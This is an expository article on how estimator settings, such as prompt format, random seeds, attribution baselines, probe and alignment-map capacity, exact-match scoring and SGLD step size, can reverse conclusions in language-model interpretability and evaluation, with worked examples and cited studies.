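# How Estimator Settings Change the Conclusions of Interpretability and Evaluation Metrics

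## What a measurement setting is and how it can change a finding

A measurement setting, or estimator hyperparameter, is a choice about how to measure a model, such as how to word the prompt, how many samples to draw or which program defaults to keep. It is part of the measuring procedure, not a property of the model. Researchers make these choices both in interpretability, where they might measure how much an internal component contributes to an answer, and in evaluation, where they might measure how often a model solves a problem or refuses a harmful request. Many settings hardly affect the result, but some determine which of two models scores higher.

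A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes them, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations, which are the data that interpretability methods analyze. At each step the model assigns a score z to every possible next token. The program then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the decoding temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A temperature near zero almost always yields the top-scoring token, and a higher one makes the program pick lower-scoring tokens more often. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random draws, so rerunning the program with a different seed repeats the procedure with new draws. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and a benchmark score is usually the share of answers that the rule counts as correct.

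### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Suppose someone wants to know how long their trip to work takes. The estimand is the quantity they want to know, which might be the average door-to-door time on a working morning. The estimator is the method they use, such as timing ten trips and averaging them, and the estimate is the result, such as 41 minutes. The estimate can be inaccurate because it snowed on three of the ten days. It can also be an accurate estimate of a different quantity, such as the travel time from the station, if that is where the commuter started timing.

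Language-model benchmarks have the same ambiguity. *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance on evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a single accuracy score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A model that gets 70% of the questions right may have an estimate of about 70% for both, but the uncertainty differs. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from variation in the model's answers to the same question, whereas uncertainty about generalized accuracy also comes from which questions happened to be included. When NIST analysed 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether one model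 is judged better than another can depend on which quantity is being estimated.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, address this with a practice from clinical trials. They want evaluators to choose an estimator only after writing down the population of interest, how they will gather data and handle its flaws, the metric, and the rule for combining results. They argue that an evaluation without a stated estimand only produces measurements, because nobody can say what the number was supposed to approximate.

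### Three kinds of setting

Some settings, such as the baseline in an attribution method, define the quantity being measured. An attribution method divides a model's output among the parts of its input by comparing the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image. Suppose a toy model multiplies two inputs, x = 2 and y = 3, to give 6. One common method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each variable's effect along that line. With a baseline of (0, 0), it assigns 3 to x and 3 to y. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 1.5 to x and 4.5 to y. Both results are exact, and more computation won't reduce the difference, because they measure contributions relative to different baselines. The analyst can only state the baseline and explain why it suits the question.

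Other settings control how accurately the procedure computes a quantity the analyst has already defined. A computer cannot follow the straight line continuously, so it moves in steps. With the baseline at (0, 0) and each effect measured at the start of a step, ten steps give x a credit of 2.7 and a hundred give 2.97, approaching 3. The step size of a sampler, a program that explores a space of possibilities through many small random moves, has a similar role. Analysts can test such settings with a convergence check, in which they repeat the computation at finer settings until the result stops changing. If a finding reverses when the number of steps increases, the earlier computation had not converged.

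The remaining settings, such as the seed and the choice of which questions or prompts to sample, select a random draw. No seed is the correct one, so there is no right value to converge to and the choice needs little justification. The analyst should repeat the measurement, average the results, and give an interval. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". If one run has variance σ², the average of K independent runs has variance σ²/K, so four times as many runs halve the standard error. Setting a seed means passing one number to every random generator the software uses. The textbook gives code for this and warns that two runs on graphics processors may still not match bit for bit.

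Averaging works only with enough draws. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) correlated two scores of how difficult each training image is, averaging each over two training seeds. Seed noise pulls the correlation towards zero. The textbook correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the differences between images that would reappear under a new seed. With two seeds, the reliability estimates were so noisy that some fell near or below zero, and in 70 of 100 image classes the corrected correlation exceeded one in magnitude, which is impossible.

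It is also easy to average over the wrong thing. Many evaluations use a judge, here a language model that grades other models' answers, and judges may disagree about which system is better. In the model of *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), part of the error in comparing systems comes from the questions and part from the judges. With n questions and m judges, the error variance is roughly

a/n + b/m + c/(nm),

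where a measures how much the systems' relative standing changes from question to question, b how much it changes from judge to judge, and c everything left over. As n grows without limit, b/m stays where it was. Running more questions is the usual response to a noisy evaluation, and against this component the paper calls it "futile".

Rerunning the same judge does not help either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. The reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, as it would have been however bad the judge was. When a judge's scores do vary between runs with a fixed prompt, the variation reflects the randomness of decoding and does not measure how much the scores would change if someone reworded the grading instruction.

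### When a setting belongs to two kinds

The same setting can define the measured quantity in one study and select a random draw in another. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which concerns automated essay scoring, fixes the training seed at 42 and leaves seed variation out of the measurement error, because a deployed scoring system is one frozen product of training that scores every candidate. For a researcher who wants to know whether a training method produces good scorers in general, the seed selects a random draw, and a result from seed 42 alone would be weak evidence. Decoding temperature can also play either role. It is part of the definition when the question concerns a product that runs at a given temperature, but closer to an incidental choice when the question is what a model can do at all.

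Li and Ni offer a working rule for when to average over prompt settings. If the name of the reported result includes the level of a setting, as in "two-shot accuracy" (the score when the prompt begins with two solved examples), they treat each level as a separate estimand, which they call a protocol, and report it by itself. If the name does not include the level and the levels are interchangeable, as with small changes of wording or the order of answer options, they average over them. They decide before looking at the data. When in doubt, they keep the levels apart, because averaging can hide a reversal and the only drawback of separating them needlessly is some loss of statistical power. The rule requires judgement, since two analysts may disagree about whether two wordings are interchangeable.

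### A changed value and a changed conclusion

Almost any setting will change a measurement's value a little, but this matters to a reader only if it changes the conclusion, meaning the sign of an effect, the order of two models, or whether a score passes a threshold. For the invented scores that follow, suppose both models answer deterministically and the evaluator has run every question of interest, so each score is exact for its prompt format.

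| Prompt format | Model P | Model Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 71% | 68% | P by 3 points |
| Question with lettered options | 76% | 72% | P by 4 points |
| Two solved examples, then the question | 66% | 76% | Q by 10 points |
| Average of the three | 71% | 72% | Q by 1 point |

Adding lettered options moves both scores by four or five points but does not change the ranking, while adding solved examples reverses it. With a pass mark of 70%, P and Q each pass under two formats and fail under one, but they fail under different formats. These disagreements do not come from a mistake in the table, and a larger question set would not resolve them. Q's average is one point higher than P's, but that does not describe any of the three situations in which someone might use the models.

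Li and Ni found that adding two solved examples to the prompt reversed the ranking of two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. They tested both on the 2,365 four-option questions of ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark, using 16 combinations of wording and option order. Llama led by 3.8 percentage points without examples, and Qwen led by 16.6 with them. Both gaps were too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Averaging the two conditions hid the reversal by putting Qwen ahead by 6.4 points. Li and Ni found 16 reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. However, most of those reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, and its drop in score on ARC disappeared when they supplied the two examples as earlier turns of a chat. The result shows how much one formatting choice can change a ranking, but it is weaker evidence of how often rankings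 reverse in general.

A conclusion drawn from a single sample can also be wrong even when the estimator is right on average. Binette and Reiter compared two models for predicting California house prices. The typical error was about $200,000 for a linear model and $74,000 for a decision tree. They then repeatedly drew 2,000 districts at random, trained both models, and estimated each model's error by cross-validation, which holds out part of the data and tests predictions on it. Averaged over 50,000 repetitions, the estimates matched the true errors almost perfectly, yet cross-validation ranked the two models wrongly in 75.3% of the repetitions. The linear model predicted prices in the negative millions for some districts with extreme values. A random sample of 2,000 can miss these districts, and cross-validation on such a sample could not detect these errors.

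### Origins in psychology and reinforcement learning

Psychologists studied much of this problem a decade earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices a study leaves open, and simulated what happens when researchers exploit them. The usual significance threshold should give a 5% false-positive rate. Letting researchers choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Also letting them choose when to stop collecting data, whether to control for gender and which experimental conditions to report raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to a song, and used the same freedoms to obtain a statistically significant but impossible result, that hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made listeners nearly a year and a half younger.

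The choice of analysis can undermine a significance test even when the researcher isn't hunting for a result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that this happens when a researcher runs only one analysis but would have chosen a different, equally reasonable one if the data had been different. The reported significance level assumes that the analysis was fixed in advance, but the researcher chose it after seeing the data.

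Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed repeating a study's analysis under every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Their example was a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. The original analysis of the first study gave a p-value of 0.012. Steegen et al. listed the reasonable ways to classify fertility and relationship status, date the menstrual cycle and exclude participants. These made 120 consistent combinations, and only 7 gave a significant result. They add that preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before collecting data, would not have exposed how much the result depended on these choices. It prevents researchers from choosing an analysis based on the data, but they would still report only one of the 120 combinations.

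*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced a closely related method that plots the results in order of size, shows which choices produced each one, and tests the whole set jointly against the hypothesis of no effect. When the method was applied to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, 37 of 1,728 reasonable analyses supported the claim. One of the three published findings the paper examined held up well, so the method does not undermine every finding.

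In machine learning, the warning about random seeds came from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. When the ten runs were split into two groups of five and averaged, the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This was one split on one unstable task, so it shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) pointed out that every paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Comparisons that small could report an improvement where none existed, and re-evaluations of reasoning gains in language models later ran into the same problem.

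*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) has since applied the multiverse design to interpretability. It studied the search for circuits, the subsets of a model's components that supposedly produce a given behaviour, in the small language model GPT-2. Of the two most common conclusions, one placed the behaviour in the model's early layers and the other placed the same behaviour in its late layers. The seed, which in this study selected the prompts to sample, accounted for almost none of the disagreement. Holding it constant lowered the share of analysis pairs with conflicting conclusions from 73.2% to 73.1%.

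## Mathematical results: settings that define the quantity measured

Researchers have derived mathematically how results depend on three settings that each help define the quantity being measured: the baseline of an attribution method, the class of functions an analyst may use to read a network's activations, and the rule that turns partly correct answers into a score.

### The baseline in integrated gradients

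*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, the straight-line method used in the previous section's toy example. The method includes a baseline because assigning credit to an input means comparing the output with what it would have been otherwise. Using only the gradient at the input, which is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes, fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit for an output it fully determines. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it a credit of 1, because the line from 0 to 2 includes the stretch where the output rises.

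For a network with output F, an input x and a baseline x′, the credit for the i-th input variable is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The integral is the average gradient along the line from x′ to x, and the factor in front is the change in variable i along that line.

Take the toy model's product again, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, now at the input (1, 1). The gradient with respect to each variable is the value of the other one. From a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α), so the average gradient is 1/2 for both variables and each gets a credit of 1/2. From a baseline of (1, 0), the line runs through (1, α). Here x1 never moves, so its credit is 0, while x2 moves a distance of 1 with a constant gradient of 1 and gets all the credit. Other baselines give still other answers:

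| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The choice of baseline can reverse which variable matters more and can make a credit negative. Every row still satisfies completeness, the rule that the credits must add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum to see whether a computation used enough steps (20 to 300 usually bring it within 5%). The check can detect too few steps but not an unsuitable baseline, because the exact credits add up correctly for any baseline.

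The method's theoretical justification also leaves the baseline open. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms, such as that a variable should get no credit if the output does not depend on it, and that two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal credit. These axioms concern the path from the baseline to the input, and they favour the straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four new sets of axioms that do single out the method, again taking the baseline as given.

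Two reasonable methods can divide the credit differently even with the same baseline. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients credits x1 with the whole output of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method changes the variables from baseline to input one at a time and averages each variable's effect on the output over all possible orders, which gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

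They advise picking a baseline that carries no signal and gives a network output close to zero, such as a black image. All four baselines in the table meet the output condition. Whether a baseline carries no signal is a matter of judgement, and they note that an image of random noise would also qualify. In 2019, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* still listed baseline selection as an open research question. With a black baseline, the term x_i − x′_i in the formula is zero for every pure black pixel, so such a pixel gets no credit even if the network relies on it. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier recognises a dark object by its darkness needs a different baseline.

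### Probes without a capacity limit

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's activations. If it predicts well, they may conclude that the network represents the property. The usual worry is that a powerful probe could learn the task by itself, so many researchers prefer simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. They proposed that the estimand of probing is mutual information,

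I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before anyone looks at the activations R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average log loss is never lower than H(T | R) except by sampling error. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. If mutual information is the target, the analyst should use the best probe available, however complex.

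Under this definition, an ideal probe would give the same number for any network that produces different activations for different sentences. The activations R are computed from the sentence S, and processing data cannot add information, so R holds no more information about T than S does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, S can in principle be computed from R, so S also holds no more information about T than R does. Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S), and the probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its own grammar, which is a fact about the language. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an untrained transformer, the standard language-model architecture, keeps its inputs distinct with probability one when its weights are random, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

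Pimentel and colleagues also estimated the information in BERT, an early language model, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits given BERT's activations and to 0.39 bits given fastText, a fixed list of word vectors that ignores context. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. On this task, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In labeling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

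They acknowledge that researchers who use simple probes may instead want to measure how easily another system could extract the information. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not offer one. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, since a network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if that layer is wide enough. Until there is such a definition, the limit on the probe is part of the estimand. A linear probe, for example, measures what a linear classifier can extract, which is a different quantity from the information present. Control tasks, covered in a later section, are one attempt to choose a sensible limit.

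### Alignment maps without a limit

A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Causal abstraction tests this by changing the activations and checking whether the output responds as a proposed algorithm predicts. One of the tasks that Sutter and colleagues studied, hierarchical equality, has four vectors as input. The answer is "true" if "x1 equals x2" and "x3 equals x4" are both true or both false. One algorithm works out the two equalities and then compares them. To test whether a network does the same, a researcher runs it on two inputs, copies the part of the activations that is supposed to hold "x1 equals x2" from one run into the other, and lets the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the one the algorithm predicts.

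A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so before swapping, the researcher applies an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and then applies the inverse map. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, trains the map to make as many swaps as possible succeed. The setting is the class of functions the map may come from. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, the linear maps in these experiments rotate or reflect the activation space, and non-linear maps can bend it.

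Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
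- The network solves the task.

Because of the last assumption, "every algorithm" means every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. The theorem also covers only swaps of values that some input could have produced. Within those limits, an analyst cannot tell from a perfect score which algorithm the network uses.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Countably many inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore give every activation vector a different value in each coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole vector. The coordinate assigned to a variable then determines that variable's value, and the unassigned coordinates retain the values of earlier variables.

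A swap creates a combination of coordinates that never occurs in an ordinary run, and the algorithm specifies an output for each such combination. Since the network is continuous, a whole region of activations produces that output, and ordinary runs use only countably many points in it. The inverse map can therefore send each combination to a different unused point in the region for its output, and the network then produces the output the algorithm specifies. In effect, the map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only reads them out.

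The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on a small network that solved the equality task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the two-equalities algorithm fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which an analyst could take as evidence of where the network does the computation. With non-linear maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so this evidence disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

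Their next experiment used language models and indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm under test checks the order in which the names recur and answers accordingly. They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, and only the larger two learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

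### Restricting the map as a hypothesis

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks this construction, but it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. Where the hypothesis is false, a linear map may miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of exceptions, such as days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix. Without the restriction, an analyst can fit almost anything, but keeping it may mean assuming what the analysis was supposed to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case.

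One of their experiments suggests that restricting the maps to linear ones can be informative. They trained networks to compute the same function by one of two equivalent formulas, "(a and b) or (b and c)" or "b and (a or c)". In the layer where they had placed the variables, the formula in use got a perfect score with linear maps, while the other got about 0.75 or 0.65, depending on which formula the network had learned. With non-linear maps, the two formulas scored almost the same. However, the test favours linear maps, because training had put the variables into designated neurons, where a linear map could find them. The result is therefore only weak evidence about networks that encode their variables in some other way.

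*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a 2025 philosophical reply, accepts the theorem but disputes how damaging it is. It treats alignment under any map as a minimal notion of implementing an algorithm, since the map does give control over the network's output. But it holds that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a network has learned to check whether a price lies between two others, the explanation should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira. A map that doesn't reflect how the network itself works is unlikely to pass this test. On this view, linear maps' record of helping with such predictions only partly justifies using them, and some networks may need more complex maps.

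A result in the dilemma paper supports this view. The main language-model experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which the original test could not do. The result covers only one task and one model, so the check is promising but not a general solution.

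*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that linear maps can mislead as well. It starts with a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and adds one neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Suppose its value is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the value along the direction that controls the verb is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. A linear map can define a new coordinate along a direction halfway between these two. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises the number value by 1, from singular to plural. The verb changes from "is" to "are", so the model appears to use gender to choose the verb.

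Real models have no such added neuron, but they often have directions that separate inputs by a property the model doesn't use for the task. Training linear maps in the usual way produced such features in two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. A high score with a linear map therefore isn't sufficient evidence that a model implements an algorithm either, although the result doesn't show how many published findings have this problem.

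### All-or-nothing scoring and emergent abilities

A scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a correct answer has 10 tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. Under exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right, the expected score is p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected share of tokens right | Expected exact-match score |
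|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02 percentage points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds almost nine. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. With p at 0.6 the expected score is 0.6%, and on 100 questions such a model is more likely than not to get none right. (Safety tests that count a success if any of several attempts works have the opposite effect, turning small probabilities into large scores.)

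In this simple model, the two metrics always rank models in the same order, because p^10 rises whenever p does. The rankings can differ when errors cluster. A model that gets exactly nine of the ten tokens right on every question scores 90% by token and zero by exact match. A model that answers 60% of the questions perfectly and gets half the tokens right on the rest scores 80% by token and 60% by exact match. Which model is better depends on whether a nearly correct answer has any value. A nearly correct bank account number is usually useless, but a translation with one wrong word may still be useful.

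This arithmetic was central to a dispute about how language models improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergence was a "mirage" that appears only under nonlinear or discontinuous metrics. In the table, exact-match scores of 0.1% and 3% alone give little reason to expect 90%, whereas the per-token scores rise steadily throughout.

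One answer to Schaeffer and colleagues was that some tasks have a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2024 paper, studied a retrieval problem for which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. Changing the metric does not remove that limit, so the result is a good counterexample to the claim that emergence is always a product of the metric. It does not show that the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have the same cause, and larger language models differ from smaller ones in much more than their number of layers.

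*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey first posted in 2025, found that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps but not others. In some cases the results are bimodal across training seeds, meaning that some runs acquire the ability and others do not, with few in between. Suppose that three of ten runs score 95% and the other seven score 5%. The average is 32%, which is far from every run's score. If the share of successful runs grows steadily with model size, averaging over seeds would produce a smooth rise and hide the disputed jump, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

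### From possible effects to actual ones

A proof can show that a setting is able to change a conclusion without showing how large the effect is in a particular study. The alignment theorem also applies to an algorithm for the equality task that only copies x1 and does everything else in a single step, but the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained for this algorithm scored about 50%. Even on their own training data of 1.28 million swaps, the maps never exceeded 55%. A map fit its training data almost perfectly only when the set was reduced to 1,000 swaps, probably because the larger set required a more complex function than the map could represent.

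Finite data also affected the probing result. In theory, BERT's activations cannot hold less information about a word's part of speech than a fixed word vector does, yet Pimentel and colleagues estimated that they held less in six of the eleven languages. Similarly, the product example proves that a baseline can reverse an attribution, but finding out how often replacing a black baseline with noise changes which pixels rank highest requires a comparison on real images.

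## Tests against known values: step size and temperature in local learning coefficients

Researchers can measure the error a setting causes only when they already know the right answer, which is rare in interpretability. One such case is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number that describes the shape of the loss around a trained network. Mathematicians have worked out its exact value for a simple family of networks, so researchers can run an estimator on those networks and see how far each setting moves the estimate from the true value.

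### What the coefficient measures

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors on the data. Near the trained parameters w*, many other parameter values do almost as well. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within t of the loss at w*. As the tolerance t shrinks towards zero,

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, often 1. The exponent λ is the LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it as a local version of an older quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models with redundant parameters. With two parameters and the loss w1² + w2², the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to t, so λ = 1. With the loss w1²w2⁴, the area shrinks only as fast as t^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For any loss that curves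 upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2, half the number of parameters. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss barely changes, so their LLC is usually lower. Researchers treat a low value as a sign of a simple solution, and track the LLC during training to look for stages of learning.

To estimate it, they sample parameters near w* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

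where L_n is the average loss on n training examples, β is the inverse temperature, and the localisation strength γ keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

the average rise in loss multiplied by nβ. This works because of the volume law. If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, the number of parameters at excess loss t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Weighting them by exp(−nβt) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ leaves λ.

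### The sampler and its settings

Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts a chain of samples at w* and repeatedly adds

Δw = (ε/2)[−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + random noise of variance ε,

where ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of m examples. The gradient term pulls the chain towards lower loss, the localisation term pulls it back to w*, and the noise spreads it out. The analyst has to choose:

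- **Step size ε**, which scales both the pull and the noise.
- **nβ**, the weight of the data. A higher value confines the chain to lower losses. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following a theorem for large n.
- **Localisation strength γ**, which limits how far the chain can move.
- **Batch size m.** Larger batches give less noisy gradients and cost more.
- **Burn-in**, the number of early samples to discard. The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, so early samples bias the estimate downwards.
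- **Number of chains.** Averaging several reduces random error, and disagreement between them is a warning.

### An example with an exact answer

Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss is hw²/2, with its minimum at w* = 0. The true LLC is 1/2 whatever the curvature h. With exact sampling, w follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the estimate is

λ̂ = nβh / (2(nβh + γ)).

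With γ = 0 this is 1/2, the correct value. With γ = nβh it is 1/4, and more sampling will not raise it.

Finite steps cause an error in the other direction. Let γ = 0 and a = nβh. Each update multiplies w by (1 − εa/2) and adds noise of variance ε, so the variance v settles where v = (1 − εa/2)²v + ε. Solving for v and multiplying by a/2 gives

λ̂ = (1/2) / (1 − εa/4).

Setting εa = 2 doubles the estimate, and the chain diverges at εa = 4. Very small steps avoid this error, but the chain then takes longer to move away from w*, as the last column shows.

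| εa | Expected estimate once the chain has settled | Expected estimate at step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | Diverges | Diverges |

The two kinds of error can also cancel, so a correct estimate does not prove that the procedure was sound. With γ = a and εa = 1, localisation halves the estimate and the large step doubles it, which gives exactly the correct value of 1/2.

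Plain SGLD uses one step size for all directions in a network, even though their curvatures can be very different. Suppose one direction has εa = 1 and another has εa = 0.001. After 500 steps, they contribute 0.67 and 0.20 to the estimate, for a total of 0.86 when the true value is 1. A smaller step would improve the estimate for the steep direction but worsen it for the flat one, unless the analyst also ran the chain for longer.

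The sampler can also overshoot on flat-bottomed losses such as w⁴, where the gradient grows with the cube of the distance from the minimum. Beyond a distance of 1/√(εnβ), a gradient step carries the chain past the minimum to a point further out than where it started. Reducing ε moves this boundary outwards but never removes it. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence theorems for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and they prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. No theorem guarantees that the sampler works on such networks, so researchers have to test it.

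### Tests on deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinear step between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the network's loss has large flat regions. The smallest example has two layers of one number each, and its target output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to w1²w2², and its LLC is 1/2, which is less than 1, half the number of parameters. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the optimal parameters of a deep linear network of any depth and width.

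Lau and colleagues estimated local learning coefficients for random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and compared the estimates with the theoretical values from Aoyagi's formula. The two matched closely across this range, but Lau and colleagues had to tune the sampler separately for each size class. They reduced the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest and raised the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. Some runs failed because the chain diverged. Most of their tuning advice came from experience with deep linear networks, so the test provides less evidence about how well it works on other networks.

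The comparison has another weakness, which Lau and colleagues acknowledged in part. They estimated the LLC at a randomly chosen optimum, but the formula gives the minimum over all optima, so the "true" value was only a lower bound. Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by constructing optima whose LLC they could compute exactly. Their "special" optima are the most degenerate ones, where the loss is flattest and Aoyagi's formula applies. Their "generic" optima are usually less degenerate, and finding the exact LLC there takes so much computation that they could only use networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

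The tests covered five samplers: plain SGLD, two variants that give every parameter its own step size (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two variants with momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). Each was run at several step sizes on networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, was measured. Every sampler had some step size at which the average error was close to zero. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since an estimate that goes from too low to too high as the step size changes has to cross the right value somewhere. The width of the accurate range is more informative, and it was widest for RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD. For plain SGLD, a large share of the runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero, so an analyst who dropped the failed runs would be averaging only a selected subset.

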